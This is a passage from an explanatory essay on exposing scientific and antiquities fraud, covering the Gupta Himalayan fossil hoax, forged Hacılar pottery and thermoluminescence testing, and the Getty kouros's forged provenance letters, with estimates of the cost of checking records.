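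Experts denied what Gupta attributed to them. In 1974 he reported that the American specialist D. L. Clark had confirmed his identifications of Permian conodonts from Ladakh, but Clark denied it. Another 1974 paper credited Walter Sweet with commenting on conodonts from Lahaul, but Sweet wrote that November that he had never seen them. Asking the named expert is the same as an issuer check. It took only one letter, and it worked because Gupta had named a living person who could answer.

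Some of Gupta's reports contained anachronisms that a reader could find from the published literature alone. In 1970 he announced an Early Devonian fauna whose species belonged near the boundary between the Middle and Late Devonian, millions of years later. Talent also noted that Gupta had reported ammonoids (extinct shelled relatives of squid) and conodonts from the same layer, although the animals had lived 15 million years apart.

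Conodonts darken permanently as the surrounding rock heats up. Webster and his co-authors pointed out that the specimens in one 1976 paper should vary considerably in colour if they came from several American localities. Nobody seems to have checked this, since it required the specimens and Gupta did not produce them.

### Ten years between doubt and exposure

Geologists raised doubts early. In 1978 three Indian geologists warned that Gupta's account of the Sarchu area "cannot be used for any stratigraphic work". That year Klapper visited Willi Ziegler in Marburg, Germany, where Talent and another Australian, John Pickett, were also guests. The Australians had looked for fossils at about 20 of Gupta's Nepalese localities and found conodonts at only one, and those were the wrong age. Klapper and Ziegler checked some of Gupta's papers and noticed the repeated photographs. They published their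 doubts in 1979, in a chapter on dating Devonian rocks.

Ziegler already had reason to suspect Gupta, whom he had trained in conodont work. He remembered Gupta having specimens like those from Amsdell Creek. When he asked about them, Gupta said they came from Nepal. According to Lalchhandama, this happened in 1973, a year before Gupta's fieldwork there.

He kept publishing despite this, and about 65 of the 118 papers in the conodont bibliography date from 1980 to 1989. In 1980 two Lucknow palaeontologists, P. N. Agarwal and S. N. Singh, set out contradictions between his species lists and remarked that they made no sense "unless they are serious printing mistakes". Klapper and Ziegler had also thought at first that the duplicate photograph might be an accident. Specialists in different fossil groups each saw only part of the pattern, and an error looks much less like fraud in one paper than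 in thirty.

Talent worked out the hoax after he found Moroccan ammonoids in a Paris fossil shop that looked identical to those Gupta had published as Himalayan. In August 1987, at a conference in Calgary, he showed the two sets side by side with Gupta in the audience. The organisers wrote to Panjab University, which appears to have done nothing. A 50-page paper followed in 1988 in a German series with few readers. The case became widely known only in April 1989, when *Nature* published Talent's summary and *Science* ran its own investigation.

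### Co-authors and citations

The co-authors made the papers much more believable than Gupta could have alone. Webster wrote nine with him, and J. B. Waterhouse of the University of Queensland wrote 19. Most of the co-authors identified fossils, and many of their identifications were right. But a conodont specialist would identify a specimen correctly whether it came from Kashmir or New York, so the identification was no evidence of where it was found. Readers who saw a respected co-author on a paper about the Himalayas reasonably assumed that he vouched for both the identification and the findspot.

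After the exposure, Heinrich Erben of Bonn, who had described the ammonoids with Gupta, wrote that his responsibility for their paper was "restricted to its taxonomical and morphological parts" and to the illustrations. This is a fair account of what he did, but readers could not have learned it from a joint paper in the usual form.

Some of Gupta's co-authors saw warning signs before they published. Philippe Janvier of the natural history museum in Paris described a fossil fish skull that Gupta said came from Ladakh. He then learned from the Chinese palaeontologist Mee-mann Chang that the same fish was common in Yunnan, where people gave specimens to visitors. Janvier asked Gupta to hold the paper and published a note calling the fossils "strikingly similar", but the joint paper still came out in 1982. In London in 1972, S. B. Bhatia, another Panjab colleague, concluded that the tiny crustaceans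 Gupta had given him matched a fauna from Oklahoma. He published them as Himalayan ten years later, though Lalchhandama says he did so in good faith. Such matches are easy to explain away because finding the same species in two distant places can be a genuine discovery about ancient seas.

Vinod Singh Chhetri, a Nepalese geologist, was listed as a co-author on a 1977 paper without his knowledge. He later testified that he and Gupta had never reached the conodont locality.

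Citations then made the localities look well established. Gupta wrote review after review, sometimes repeating the text word for word, and cited mostly himself. He cited 33 of his own papers in a 1979 review, 45 in 1981 and 64 in 1989. A reader who followed the references would find several papers that agreed but all depended on the same claim. A chapter in a 1985 reference work on the world's Carboniferous rocks also repeated a conodont list that Webster and his co-authors consider bogus. The proceedings of the Calgary conference include a chapter by Gupta and the Canadian geologist Michael Brookfield that lists several species of the Phulchauki fauna, which Klapper and Ziegler had traced to New York a decade earlier. Down To Earth's *The fraud of the century* reported in 1994 that some of the errors had entered textbooks and might take decades to correct.

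### The audit, paper by paper

After 1989 palaeontologists had to decide what to do with hundreds of papers, some of which contained honest work by other people. Webster and colleagues went through the conodont papers one at a time and asked who had collected the samples. Budurov and Milan Sudar wrote that they could vouch for four papers on Kashmir, because Budurov and an Indian colleague had collected the rock and Budurov had processed it, but not for four on Ladakh and Spiti, because Gupta had supplied the specimens. Webster's group classed the Ladakh and Spiti localities as dubious unless independently verified. For two more papers, letters named another person as the collector.

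In effect, the auditors were looking for a chain of custody that did not pass through Gupta, and any gap in it was enough to raise doubt. Brookfield had measured one rock section himself, but Gupta reportedly collected and processed the samples afterwards. Bassi said that Gupta had tampered with the rock column he supplied for a 1988 paper, and that the paper should be withdrawn.

The letters are weaker evidence than field notebooks because co-authors wrote them years later, with their own work at stake. One of the four papers that Budurov vouched for contains a specimen that Gupta had already published from a different locality. Even so, asking who collected the specimens was the quickest way to separate usable records from useless ones.

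The Geological Society of India audited the 19 papers that Gupta had published in its journal and printed the results in 1991 as *The Himalayan Fossil Controversy*. Nearly all the papers lacked a precise locality. One gave coordinates for an area more than 120 kilometres across, and another gave coordinates to the second that were at least 14.5 kilometres off. The scale printed in one figure implied that fossils normally about the size of a rice grain were 15 to 40 centimetres long. The society admitted that its referees and editor had apparently passed most of the papers without strict scrutiny because they were short preliminary notes. It asked Gupta for his collections and locality details, received no reply, and told readers to ignore the records until someone proved that the fossils were in the rock.

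Talent, Dangol and Chhetri (1991) recommended in *Biostratigraphic reports* ignoring all of Gupta's illustrated reports of fossils from Nepal except one, which covered a fauna that someone else was known to have collected.

Waterhouse objected in *Nature* that he could vouch for much of the material, that Talent had never examined the specimens, and that the worst he saw was hasty work. He had been to some of the sites, so his evidence carries weight there, and some of the fossils probably were Himalayan. Gupta had reported one fossil sea lily from Ladakh, and Ahluwalia traced it to limestone in Lahaul, another part of the range. But the published findspot was still false, and Waterhouse's visits don't support the localities reported for the conodonts.

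### What checking costs

Nobody recorded the hours, so these figures are rough guesses. Nine of the society's 19 papers ran to two pages or less. Someone with a drawer of specimens would probably need at most one working day to invent such a record. A specialist might also need a day to check it by comparing the species list and photographs with older work and writing to the co-authors.

Field checks take more work. Talent reports that the Geological Survey of India sent an expedition to seven of Gupta's localities and found all seven spurious, and that seven authors wrote up the results. If all seven authors went, and the trip lasted the week that Lalchhandama mentions, each locality took about five person-days. Allowing three more for dissolving rock and searching the residue brings the total to eight. Suppose that one publication in five needs such a visit.

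| Task | Days each | Publications | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing the record | 1 | 458 | 458 |
| Checking it at a desk | 1 | 458 | 458 |
| Checking it in the field | 8 | 92 | 736 |

The audit comes to 1,194 days, or more than five working years for one specialist, compared with about two for inventing the localities. That is 2.6 times as long, not counting the work behind some 40 published exposures of the hoax and a two-year official inquiry.

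If software cut the work of inventing a record to six minutes, inventing 458 records would take less than six working days. Software could also do much of the desk checking, but the field visits would still take 736 days, more than 100 times as long as inventing the records. Gupta's shortage of specimens also helped the auditors, because it made him reuse photographs. Anyone with an image generator can make a new picture for every invented fossil or wildlife sighting.

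The Geological Society's rule avoids most of this work, since ignoring a record until someone proves it takes almost no effort. But the rule also excludes true records unless somebody like Budurov is able and willing to vouch for them.

### Gupta's replies and the university's response

Gupta called the accusations baseless and biased and threatened to sue Talent, according to Stars and Stripes' *Indian scholar accused of massive Fossil* (1989). In *Nature* that September, he answered that Himalayan fieldwork can seldom be done alone and listed the scientists who had gone with him. Elsewhere he explained his vague localities by Indian restrictions on detailed maps of the border region. Himalayan geologists did have to work under those restrictions, but they don't explain fossils from New York or a photograph with two findspots.

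Gupta also blamed his co-authors, accusing them of joining an international conspiracy against him. Talent replied in the SDS newsletter that Gupta was the only author of 178 of the publications, and that these contained at least as much false data as the rest. Gupta told the official inquiry that he did not remember his fieldwork well and had never kept field notes, though a geologist with real localities would normally have had notebooks to show.

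In 1990 Panjab University proposed an expedition, led by Gupta, to check the localities. A vice-chancellor suspended him in February 1991, and the next one reinstated him in January 1992. M. S. Gujral, a retired chief justice, then spent two years on an inquiry and found him guilty on all charges in a 151-page report. In September 1994 only five of the 55 university senate members present wanted to dismiss him. The university reprimanded him, stopped his annual pay rises and barred him from administrative posts. He stopped teaching palaeontology but stayed on the staff, and retired in 2002 by most accounts. Gujral cleared the co-authors, but Ahluwalia, who had publicly supported Talent, later failed to win promotion.

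Lalchhandama found in 2024 that no journal had retracted any of the papers. Gupta (1976), in *Zur Conodonten-Stratigraphie der Mittel- und Obertrias des Himalayas*, a survey of Triassic conodonts published by the Austrian Academy of Sciences, is still online. Webster and his co-authors called its localities dubious in 1993, but a reader has to know about their bibliography to find the warning.

The affair may also have made it harder for honest Indian scientists to be believed. In 1998 Rafat Azmi reported very old fossils from the Vindhyan rocks of central India, and leading palaeontologists who examined his samples decided they were not fossils. An Indian team visited the site in 1999 and found no support for his claims. Lalchhandama connects this reception to the Gupta case, though the sceptics also had technical objections. In 2009 a Swedish team confirmed Azmi's fossils were genuine,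 and in 2017 it named one of them, an alga about 1.6 billion years old, after him.

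## The Hacılar pottery: laboratory dating and how forgers adapted

Hacılar is a prehistoric settlement in south-western Turkey. In the 1960s museums and collectors paid high prices for painted pots and clay figurines that supposedly came from it. Villagers had dug up some of these pieces illegally and made others themselves. In 1971 an Oxford study exposed many of the fakes by measuring how much radiation the clay had absorbed since its last firing. Forgers have since found several ways to pass that test, so laboratories have had to add other tests.

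### How the pots reached the museums

The British archaeologist James Mellaart first dug at Hacılar for 16 days in September 1957, and excavations continued until 1960. In *Hacılar*, he describes a mound about 150 metres across that rose only a metre and a half above the surrounding fields. Before the excavations, archaeologists knew of no settlement in Anatolia, the Asian part of Turkey, older than the Early Bronze Age. The pottery at Hacılar was several thousand years older.

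*Elli Yıllık Bir Arkeoloji Öyküsü* (Çongur, 2022) reviews a book by the Turkish archaeologist Refik Duru about what happened next. During the official dig, some villagers dug small holes nearby and sold their finds to collectors in Istanbul and İzmir. The pieces then went on to the main European markets. Some villagers also began making copies for small sums, and by the early 1960s this had become a large business.

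Buyers often had only a seller's word for where a piece came from. Scoop, a New Zealand news site, quotes a 1967 account by Kenneth Pearson and Patricia Connor of a visit to a collector who said he owned about 1,900 items. Among them were several pots from Hacılar. He attributed some Early Bronze Age pieces from another site to the Neolithic site of Çatal Hüyük.

The figurines that Mellaart excavated were mostly broken, while the ones that dealers offered were often complete and of better quality. The dealers' pieces could have been fakes, but looters might also have found a cemetery, where whole pots often survive. Style could not settle the question, according to Degryse, Shortland and Braekmans (2024), in *Forgeries and Archaeology*, because the excavated pieces were too varied to serve as a good reference set.

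### How thermoluminescence works

Thermoluminescence (TL) is the faint light that some crystals give off when heated, in addition to the ordinary glow of a hot object. It can date the last firing of a pot:

1. Clay and soil contain small amounts of radioactive elements. Their radiation knocks electrons loose inside crystals such as quartz, and defects in the crystals trap some of these electrons.
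2. Raw clay has been collecting trapped electrons for geological ages. Firing it at about 500 °C or more empties the traps and sets the clock to zero.
3. After the firing, the traps slowly fill again.
4. A laboratory drills out a little powder and heats it. The electrons escape and release their energy as light, so an older pot glows more brightly.
5. The laboratory then exposes some of the grains to a radioactive source of known strength, to find out how large a dose produces that much light.

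The age follows from a division:

$$\text{age}=\frac{\text{dose absorbed since firing}}{\text{dose absorbed per year}}$$

Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Preliminary Investigation on the Identification of Artificial Irradiation*, tested a porcelain shard whose mark names the Jiajing emperor, who ruled China from 1521 to 1567. (The paper gives the dates of an earlier reign.) The shard had absorbed about 2,134 milligrays of radiation. Chinese porcelain absorbs 4.9 milligrays a year on average, which makes the shard about 435 years old. But the yearly figure is uncertain by 0.9 either way, so the shard could easily be anywhere from 370 to 530 years old, a range that includes the emperor's reign.

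The yearly dose is the weak point, because part of it comes from the soil around the pot. University researchers can measure the soil where an object was found. Nobody knows where a looted piece was found, so a commercial laboratory has to estimate the soil's contribution from published reports on the region or measure only the radiation from the object itself. Michel Brent reported in *The Limits of TL* (*Archaeology* magazine, 2001) that most commercial laboratories had dropped the word "dating" from their brochures for this reason.

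Even a 20% error in dating would hardly have mattered at Hacılar, because a pot fired 7,500 years ago has absorbed about 750 times as much radiation as one fired ten years ago. The test is harder when the copies are old too. Italian Renaissance pottery needs extra measurements because there are so many nineteenth-century copies, according to Physics World's *Antique dealers turn to physics*.

### Forty-eight of sixty-six

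The Metropolitan Museum in New York, the Ashmolean Museum in Oxford and Bristol Museum took part in the project to test the doubtful pieces. Aitken, Moorey and Ucko (1971) published the results in *The authenticity of vessels and figurines in the Hacilar Style*. Of 66 objects, 48 were forgeries, a figure Degryse and colleagues confirm. The researchers reached that total by combining several tests, though it is often attributed to thermoluminescence alone.

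Most of the pieces gave a recent firing date. A defender could reasonably answer that they were ancient but soft, and that somebody had recently refired them to harden them, much as conservators do with ancient clay tablets today. The researchers tested this with a newer technique called pre-dose dating, which relies on the fact that the more radiation quartz has absorbed before it is heated, the more sensitive to radiation it becomes. An ancient pot that had been refired would show signs of its first firing, but the recently fired pieces showed none.

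The team also compared the chemistry of the clay. The excavated pottery and local clays formed one group, which included all the pieces with ancient dates. Most of the recently fired pieces formed a different group, from an unknown source. But a minority matched the local clay, so a chemical test alone would not have detected those fakes.

The cheapest test, which the forgers had apparently not anticipated, worked surprisingly well. Genuine pieces had a hard crust of calcite from the chalky soil around the site, while many of the fakes had a softer white layer based on clay. Testers could tell the two apart with a drop of nitric acid.

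The 73% fake rate is one of the few actual counts in a field that mostly relies on impressions, such as Thomas Hoving's estimate of 40%. It can't be applied to the whole antiquities market because museums already had reasons to suspect these objects. Duru's book links the test directly to the end of the trade. According to Çongur, interest in Hacılar pieces declined once buyers learned that thermoluminescence could expose the fakes, and the business was largely over after 1971.

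### Old clay in new objects

Dealers soon came to depend on the test. By the early 2000s, Physics World reported, they needed a certificate to sell any piece of a commonly forged type. This gave forgers a good reason to study how laboratories worked.

Forgers of pottery horses from China's Tang dynasty (618 to 907) set fragments of ancient pottery into the underside or base, because laboratories usually took their samples there, where the hole wouldn't show. Oxford Authentication, which the physicist Doreen Stoneham founded in 1997 to test ceramics, also finds modern porcelain with an entire ancient base. Forgers hide the join with acrylic paint, which acetone dissolves.

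Laboratories responded by taking more samples from less obvious places. That costs more, and in 2001 Brent found that commercial firms generally sampled only two parts of a piece to stay profitable. Scientists at those firms told him that two samples were too few.

Some fakes are made of ancient material throughout. *Terracotta Artefacts Is Thermoluminescence Analysis Sufficient for Authentication?* describes Chinese pieces that had passed the test but proved to be recent. Forgers had carved some from plain, worthless ancient ceramics and made others from powdered ancient pottery and modern glue. Drilling in a different place does not help, because the clay is old. CT scans, like the one that exposed Archaeoraptor, can show how a piece was put together, and chemical tests can find the glue.

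### Artificial radiation

Other forgers irradiated new pieces so that the clay would glow as if it were old. Laboratories found a good way to detect this in ordinary pottery. Radioactive atoms inside the clay give off alpha particles, which travel such a tiny distance that a radiation source outside the pot can't deliver them to the interior. Laboratories can measure the dose by two methods, only one of which detects the alpha particles' contribution. In a genuine pot, that method gives a clearly higher figure. If the two figures are about equal, the dose probably came from outside.

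This comparison does not work well for porcelain. Porcelain is fired at much higher temperatures, which creates a mineral called mullite, whose glow overlaps with that of quartz. Li and colleagues gave grains from a modern replica three doses chosen to imitate Ming, Yuan and Song porcelain, and got ages similar to those of the real pieces.

They did find some differences. The irradiated grains glowed more brightly and gave smoother curves, and their readings at three test doses lay closer to a straight line. The authors suggest using these differences in a direct comparison:

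1. Measure the dose in one part of the sample.
2. Heat another part to 700 °C, which erases its natural signal.
3. Give that part the same dose artificially and compare the two.

The results should differ clearly in an ancient piece but be nearly the same in an irradiated fake, because centuries of slow natural radiation don't have quite the same effect as a few seconds of laboratory radiation.

The evidence for this is thin so far. The study used five old pieces and one replica, and made the full comparison on only one shard. It set the cut-off for the straight-line measure at a value that separated those samples, so the cut-off still needs testing on new ones. The study also reports that some very fine ancient porcelain behaves like modern porcelain, and it offers no solution for a genuine 300-year-old piece irradiated to look 600 years old.

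### The magnetic test of 2026

Vaknin, Cych and colleagues (2026), in *Viscous remanent magnetization authentication method for archaeological artifacts*, describe a test that does not depend on radiation. They wanted one partly because laboratory results had failed to settle some famous disputes. One was over Glozel, a French hamlet where a farming family unearthed thousands of objects in the 1920s. Archaeologists had dismissed the finds as a hoax, but in 1974 scientists used thermoluminescence to date objects from the site to between 700 BC and AD 100. The archaeologists replied that none of them looked like anything else from that region and period. A later French study dated most of the finds to the Middle Ages and found forgeries among them.

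A Jerusalem court tried a collector and a dealer over several objects, including a stone burial box supposedly made for James, the brother of Jesus. Experts had concluded that some of the objects, including clay ones, were probably fake. In 2012, after seven years, the court acquitted both of the main forgery charges because the prosecution had not proved forgery beyond reasonable doubt.

The new test uses the iron minerals in clay, which record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as a pot cools in the kiln. The pot later lies in the ground at a different angle, and over the centuries the magnetization of its least stable grains realigns with the field. This second, weaker signal is called viscous remanent magnetization (VRM). Heating erases it, and the longer it took to build up, the higher the temperature needed to erase it.

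Yoav Vaknin, the lead author, had already used magnetism another way, by checking whether a pot had recorded Earth's magnetic field as it was in the pot's supposed period. This test works only for periods when the field was very different from today's, as he told Eos in *Credible or Counterfeit*.

For the VRM test, the researchers heated each specimen in steps of 10 °C, starting at 50 °C, and measured its magnetism after each step. A computer simulation had predicted that a signal 1,000 years old would disappear at about 112 °C. The signal lasted beyond that temperature in all 19 ancient specimens, which came from 15 royal storage jars of the kingdom of Judah and four other excavated sherds. It disappeared below that temperature in all 26 modern specimens, which were six pots from traditional kilns, 16 clay seal impressions that the team had made and four souvenirs from shops in Jerusalem.

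This result is stronger than the porcelain study's because the threshold came from the simulation, not from the specimens. The test made no mistakes on 26 modern and 19 ancient pieces, but with samples that small it could still pass up to about 11% of fakes and fail up to about 15% of genuine pieces (both at 95% confidence). At those rates, the likelihood ratio would be about 8, below the 12 that the buyer in the first section needed from a separate check in a market full of false papers. The true ratio is probably much higher, but none of the 26 modern pieces was made to beat this test.

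The researchers then tried the method on three objects that the Israel Antiquities Authority had confiscated from the illegal trade. The results were consistent with all three being ancient. One of them, a small jug, gave a confusing reading of 351 °C, which the team had to explain by a second heating, perhaps in a fire in antiquity. Black marks on the jug support this explanation.

The test can fail if a pot lay in the ground at the same angle as in the kiln. It also can't reliably identify genuine objects less than 1,000 years old, or forgeries that are several decades or centuries old. Yuan and Ming porcelain, which forgers often irradiate, is therefore too young for the test.

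The magnetic test is useful mainly because it catches some fakes that can pass thermoluminescence. In the table, its entries for old fragments and recarved pieces are inferences from how the test works.

| Type of fake | Thermoluminescence | Magnetic test | Another way to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pot with ancient fragments set into it | Passes if the sample comes from a fragment | Passes if the sample comes from a fragment | More samples, CT scan |
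| Powdered ancient pottery and glue | Passes | Fails | Chemical test for glue |
| Ancient plain piece with new carving | Passes | Probably passes | Expert study of the carving |
| New pot with artificial radiation | May pass | Fails, if its supposed age is over 1,000 years | Check for alpha particles (pottery only) |

Vaknin expects forgers to respond to this test too. In Smithsonian magazine's *Researchers Have Figured Out How to Spot Fake Ancient Pottery*, he said that scientists publish their methods while forgers work in secret, so forgers "can read our papers and figure out ways to trick our methods".

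### What testing costs and what it leaves out

A thermoluminescence test costs about $400, which is reasonable for an expensive piece but not for a cheap one. In *Anatolian pottery vessel*, the London dealer Rupert Wace offers a Hacılar-type pot with a report from Oxford Authentication and compares it with one that Christie's sold for $23,900 in 2003. The test would cost less than 2% of that price.

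Testing is also slow compared with making documents. In the early 2000s, Oxford Authentication's three staff tested about 3,000 samples a year, or roughly four per person each working day, and about 40 representatives around the world helped collect them. Generative AI doesn't speed up the drilling, but it also doesn't make it easier to irradiate a pot or carve an old one, and a forger has to repeat that work for every object.

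Test certificates can also be faked. Brent saw fake terracottas in Mali with what appeared to be fake certificates from large European laboratories. A buyer can ask the laboratory whether it issued the certificate, but also needs to know that the sample came from the object on sale. Brent worried that dealers could bribe the people who took the samples, although he had no evidence that any of the samplers were dishonest.

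The damage is small but permanent. A thermoluminescence test needs about 100 milligrams of powder. San Francisco's Asian Art Museum has two very similar deer-shaped vessels from Iran, and testing showed that one was from the second millennium BCE and the other was modern. The museum's *Forgery of stag-shaped vessel* explains that the pink powder was displayed beside them so that visitors could see how little the test required. The magnetic test uses a piece small enough to fit in a container about two centimetres wide.

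Many materials can't be dated this way. Metal can't, but laboratories can test the clay from the casting mould that sometimes remains inside a bronze statue. Stone is even harder to date. Geologists can date the rock, but it may be hundreds of millions of years older than the carving, and attempts to date carved surfaces by their weathering have had little success.

Archaeologists therefore usually date stone tools by the layer they come from, which makes the tools easy to use for fraud. The Japanese archaeologist Shinichi Fujimura became famous for reported finds of tools and traces of buildings up to 600,000 years old, until a newspaper reporter filmed him pushing tools from his own collection into the ground. Degryse and colleagues say he probably planted evidence at 42 or more sites. As with Gupta's fossils, the objects were real but the findspots were false.

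Even a perfectly accurate date cannot show who owned an object or where it was found. Archaeology Magazine's *Antiquities Fraudsters Exposed* (2026) calls the result for the three objects confiscated in Israel "bittersweet", because genuine pieces on the illegal market have probably been looted.

The 18 Hacılar pieces that passed in 1971 have the same problem. In 1983 a villager named Şerife Özel told Duru that she had made a lot of money digging up painted pots after Mellaart left, and offered to show him the place. In 1985 and 1986 Duru's team dug in fields that Mellaart had marked as a cemetery. They found plaster floors, some pottery and bone tools, but no graves or painted pots. Duru suspects that looters took many "Hacılar" pieces from other sites in the region and used the famous name to sell them.

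## The Getty kouros and the 2026 Sotheby's case: paperwork exposed by anachronisms

Laboratories can't date a marble statue by its last firing, as they can a ceramic, so buyers rely more on experts and papers. In 1985 the J. Paul Getty Museum in California bought a marble statue of a youth that was supported by both. The letters that came with it turned out to be forged, but the museum has never established whether the statue itself is ancient. In May 2026 a London court sentenced a man who had offered the auction house Sotheby's a group of stone figures with forged invoices. In both cases investigators found anachronisms in the papers, such as a postcode or typeface that did not yet exist on the document's date.

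### How the Getty bought the statue

Greek sculptors of the sixth century BCE carved statues of standing nude youths, called kouroi (singular kouros). About a dozen complete ones survive. In 1983 Gianfranco Becchina, a dealer in Basel, offered the Getty one about two metres tall, and it arrived on 18 September in seven pieces. According to its provenance papers, a Geneva doctor named Jean Lauffenburger had owned it since the 1930s.

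In the J. Paul Getty Museum's *The Getty Kouros Colloquium* (1993), Marion True, who later became the museum's curator of antiquities, describes the early worries about the statue. Nobody could say where it had been excavated. It was almost complete, yet its supposed owner had left it in pieces for fifty years. Its surface was pale and floury and lacked the translucency of other Greek marble.

Trafficking Culture's *Getty Kouros* (2012), a case study from a research project on the antiquities trade, reports that more than thirty experts inspected the statue and that the museum bought it despite reservations about its proportions and style. One trustee, the art historian Federico Zeri, opposed the purchase. Thomas Hoving, the former Metropolitan Museum director, quotes him in Artnet's *Artful Tom, a Memoir* as saying that the fingernails were far too natural for the sixth century BCE. The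 museum approved the purchase in January 1985 and put the statue on view in late 1986.

The Getty did not disclose the price, and published figures range from nearly $9 million to $12 million. The best-supported figure is $9.5 million. Trafficking Culture takes it from a 2011 book about the museum, and Hoving says it appeared in internal documents that someone at the Getty leaked to the journalist Geraldine Norman.

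### The crust on the marble

A scientific result did much to persuade the museum. The marble is dolomitic, meaning it contains magnesium as well as calcium, and probably came from the Greek island of Thasos. The geologist Stanley Margolis reported that magnesium had leached out of the surface, leaving a crust of calcite 10 to 50 thousandths of a millimetre thick. Scientists thought this process, called dedolomitization, took centuries and that no forger could imitate it.

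Both parts of the argument failed. In 1991 a laboratory produced the same change artificially, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Anatomy of a Controversy*. Further tests showed that the crust was mostly a different mineral, calcium oxalate, so the disputed process had not formed it. Calcium oxalate forms when this kind of marble meets oxalic acid. Lichens produce the acid naturally, but artists and forgers also use it to clean stone.

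The museum's conservators then tried more than 200 times to make a matching crust, treating marble samples with acids, soils, clays, gases, and plant and animal extracts. A few results looked right to the naked eye, but none resembled the statue's crust under high magnification. Hoving says a student at a California college did re-create the surface. The accounts may not conflict, since Hoving describes the surface's colour, while the conservators also compared its microscopic structure.

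Two hundred failed attempts to copy the crust are some evidence that it is natural. But the conservators dropped any recipe after one trial if it was too exotic, expensive or slow, because they reasoned that a forger would want something practical. A forger hoping for millions of dollars could be more patient. Norbert Baer, a conservation scientist at New York University, also objected that failing to copy a crust is no substitute for measuring how fast such crusts grow. He found it hard to understand how anyone using X-ray tests could have mistaken one mineral for the other.

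Radiocarbon dating did not help, because nobody can know where the carbon in the oxalate came from. The crust gave an age of several thousand years, but so did crusts that the scientists had just made with acid baths. Without those fresh crusts, the date would have looked like strong evidence that the statue was authentic, which is why laboratories need to run a test on known fakes.

### Nineteen speakers, no verdict

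In May 1992 the Getty took the statue to Athens, where 19 scholars, scientists and sculptors gave papers on it. They reached no consensus. The Art Newspaper's *The Getty Kouros* (1992) reported that none of the Greek scholars present thought it genuine, although Vassilis Lambrinoudakis of Athens University wrote in his published paper that the available methods could not settle the question.

Most of the complaints were about style. True found the closest parallels for the hair in statues from around 600 BCE, for the hands in one from the second quarter of the sixth century, and for the feet in others from the third quarter. The stone came from the northern Aegean, but the carving looked like work from Athens and its neighbours. Ismini Trianti, a curator at the Acropolis Museum, thought the sculptor had copied parts of four famous kouroi. The American archaeologist Brunilde Sismondo Ridgway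 replied that excavated statues, such as the bronze Apollo from Piraeus, also mix early and late features.

Two professional sculptors studied the tool marks and came to opposite conclusions. Peter Rockwell, who worked in Rome, saw signs of a blade striking the stone at a steep angle, perhaps a carving axe, which European marble carvers had not used since the early sixteenth century. He thought a modern carver would need radical retraining to work this way. Stelios Triantis of the National Museum in Athens saw hollows and outlines cut with a fine point, which he said no sculptor of kouroi would have done. Triantis also thought the base was unlike any from the sixth century, whereas Ilse Kleemann of the German Archaeological Institute considered the base and feet among the strongest evidence that the statue was genuine.

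Ridgway explained that the argument could not end because doubters assumed the forger had copied any detail that matched a known kouros and had made a mistake in any detail that matched nothing. John Boardman of Oxford looked through pictures of accepted kouroi and asked himself how he would react if each one came onto the market without documents. Several failed his test. Even the kouros from Anavyssos in Attica, now one of the standard comparisons, at first struck people as a fake.

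The discovery of a definite fake in 1990 did not settle whether the kouros was genuine either. Jeffrey Spier, a scholar and dealer in London, told True about a marble torso in Basel whose shoulders, hands and chest resembled those of the kouros. The Getty bought it for study. Dealers gossiped that one sculptor had carved both pieces from a single block. Laboratory analysis ruled out the single block, and the torso had power-tool marks that the kouros lacked.

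The dates are also a problem for Hoving's theory that the torso was probably a trial piece for the larger statue. True was told that the torso was made in Rome in about 1984 or 1985, when the statue was already in Malibu. If so, its maker may have worked from photographs of the Getty's statue. Spier heard an earlier date, the start of the 1980s, which would leave Hoving's theory open.

### A postcode and a bank account

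Becchina used a set of letters as evidence that the statue had come from the Lauffenburger collection. Looting Matters (2008), a blog about the antiquities trade, describes them. One, dated 12 March 1952 and supposedly from Ernst Langlotz, a leading scholar of archaic sculpture, compared the statue to the Anavyssos kouros. Another, dated eight days later and signed Herman Rosenberg, repeated Langlotz's praise. A third, from 1955, was from A. E. Bigenwald, a Basel craftsman whom Lauffenburger had supposedly consulted about repairs.

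The Getty only ever had photocopies of the kouros's paperwork. When it asked for the originals, it was told they had disappeared. A German specialist in typewriters and postal codes examined the copies for the museum and concluded that a forger had assembled them from parts of other documents. The postcode on Langlotz's letterhead did not exist until 1972, twenty years after the date on the letter. Bigenwald's letterhead listed a bank account that was not opened until 1963.

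Norman reached the same conclusion by other means. Hoving writes that she found letters from scholars in different countries that had been typed on the same typewriter. She also asked two of Lauffenburger's former wives and his closest friends about the one-ton marble statue, and none of them had ever seen it.

The museum spent fourteen months studying the stone but looked closely at the letters only after it had paid. Hoving says that the curator Arthur Houghton discovered in the spring of 1986 that Langlotz's signature was false, and told the director several months before the statue went on display. Hoving was feuding with the museum and enjoyed it, so his account needs independent support. Either way, the museum could have checked a postcode in 1984 with little effort.

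### Why false letters did not make the statue false

Sellers invent histories for looted antiquities as well as for fakes, so the forged letters fit either a modern statue or an ancient one dug up illegally shortly before 1983.

Inventing an old collection for a looted piece was common at the time. Looting Matters lists four antiquities that entered American museums between 1979 and 1985 with an "old collection" in their history, including an Athenian jar in Boston, supposedly in a Basel collection since 1936. Boston's museum later returned the jar to Italy. Becchina's gallery had sold it, along with two other pieces that the museum returned. The date in the kouros's story was also well chosen, because the authorities had seized the Anavyssos kouros in Paris in 1937 and returned it to Greece, which made it easy to believe that another statue had left in the same decade unnoticed.

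How much forged papers should lower a buyer's confidence that a statue is genuine depends on how often genuine statues came with them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the buyer starts at 50% and that nine in ten fakes with an old-collection story have forged papers. If six in ten genuine statues with such a story do too, because looters supplied most of them, learning about the forgery multiplies the odds that the statue is genuine by 0.6 / 0.9, and the buyer's confidence falls only to 40%. If just one in twenty genuine statues had forged papers, it would fall to about 5%. The trade that Looting Matters describes was closer to the first case.

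Because the letters were forged, nobody can trace the statue before 1983, so a museum following the 1970 rule could not normally buy it today, whether it is ancient or modern. According to Hoving, the sale papers entitled the Getty to a refund if Becchina's provenance information was inaccurate. As far as Hoving knew, the museum never asked for one.

The statue's authenticity is still officially undecided. The Getty long labelled it "Greek, about 530 BC, or modern forgery". In April 2018 the museum left it out of its reinstalled galleries and put it in storage. Looting Matters' *The Getty kouros* (2018), citing the *Los Angeles Times* critic Christopher Knight, reports that the museum had not formally downgraded the statue, though its director, Timothy Potts, said that art historians now leaned against its being ancient. LACMA on Fire's *Getty Villa 3.0* (2018) quotes Potts as telling *The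 New York Times*, "It's fake." That is probably the majority view, but it rests on judgements of style that scholars have argued over since the 1980s.

### Four figures offered to Sotheby's

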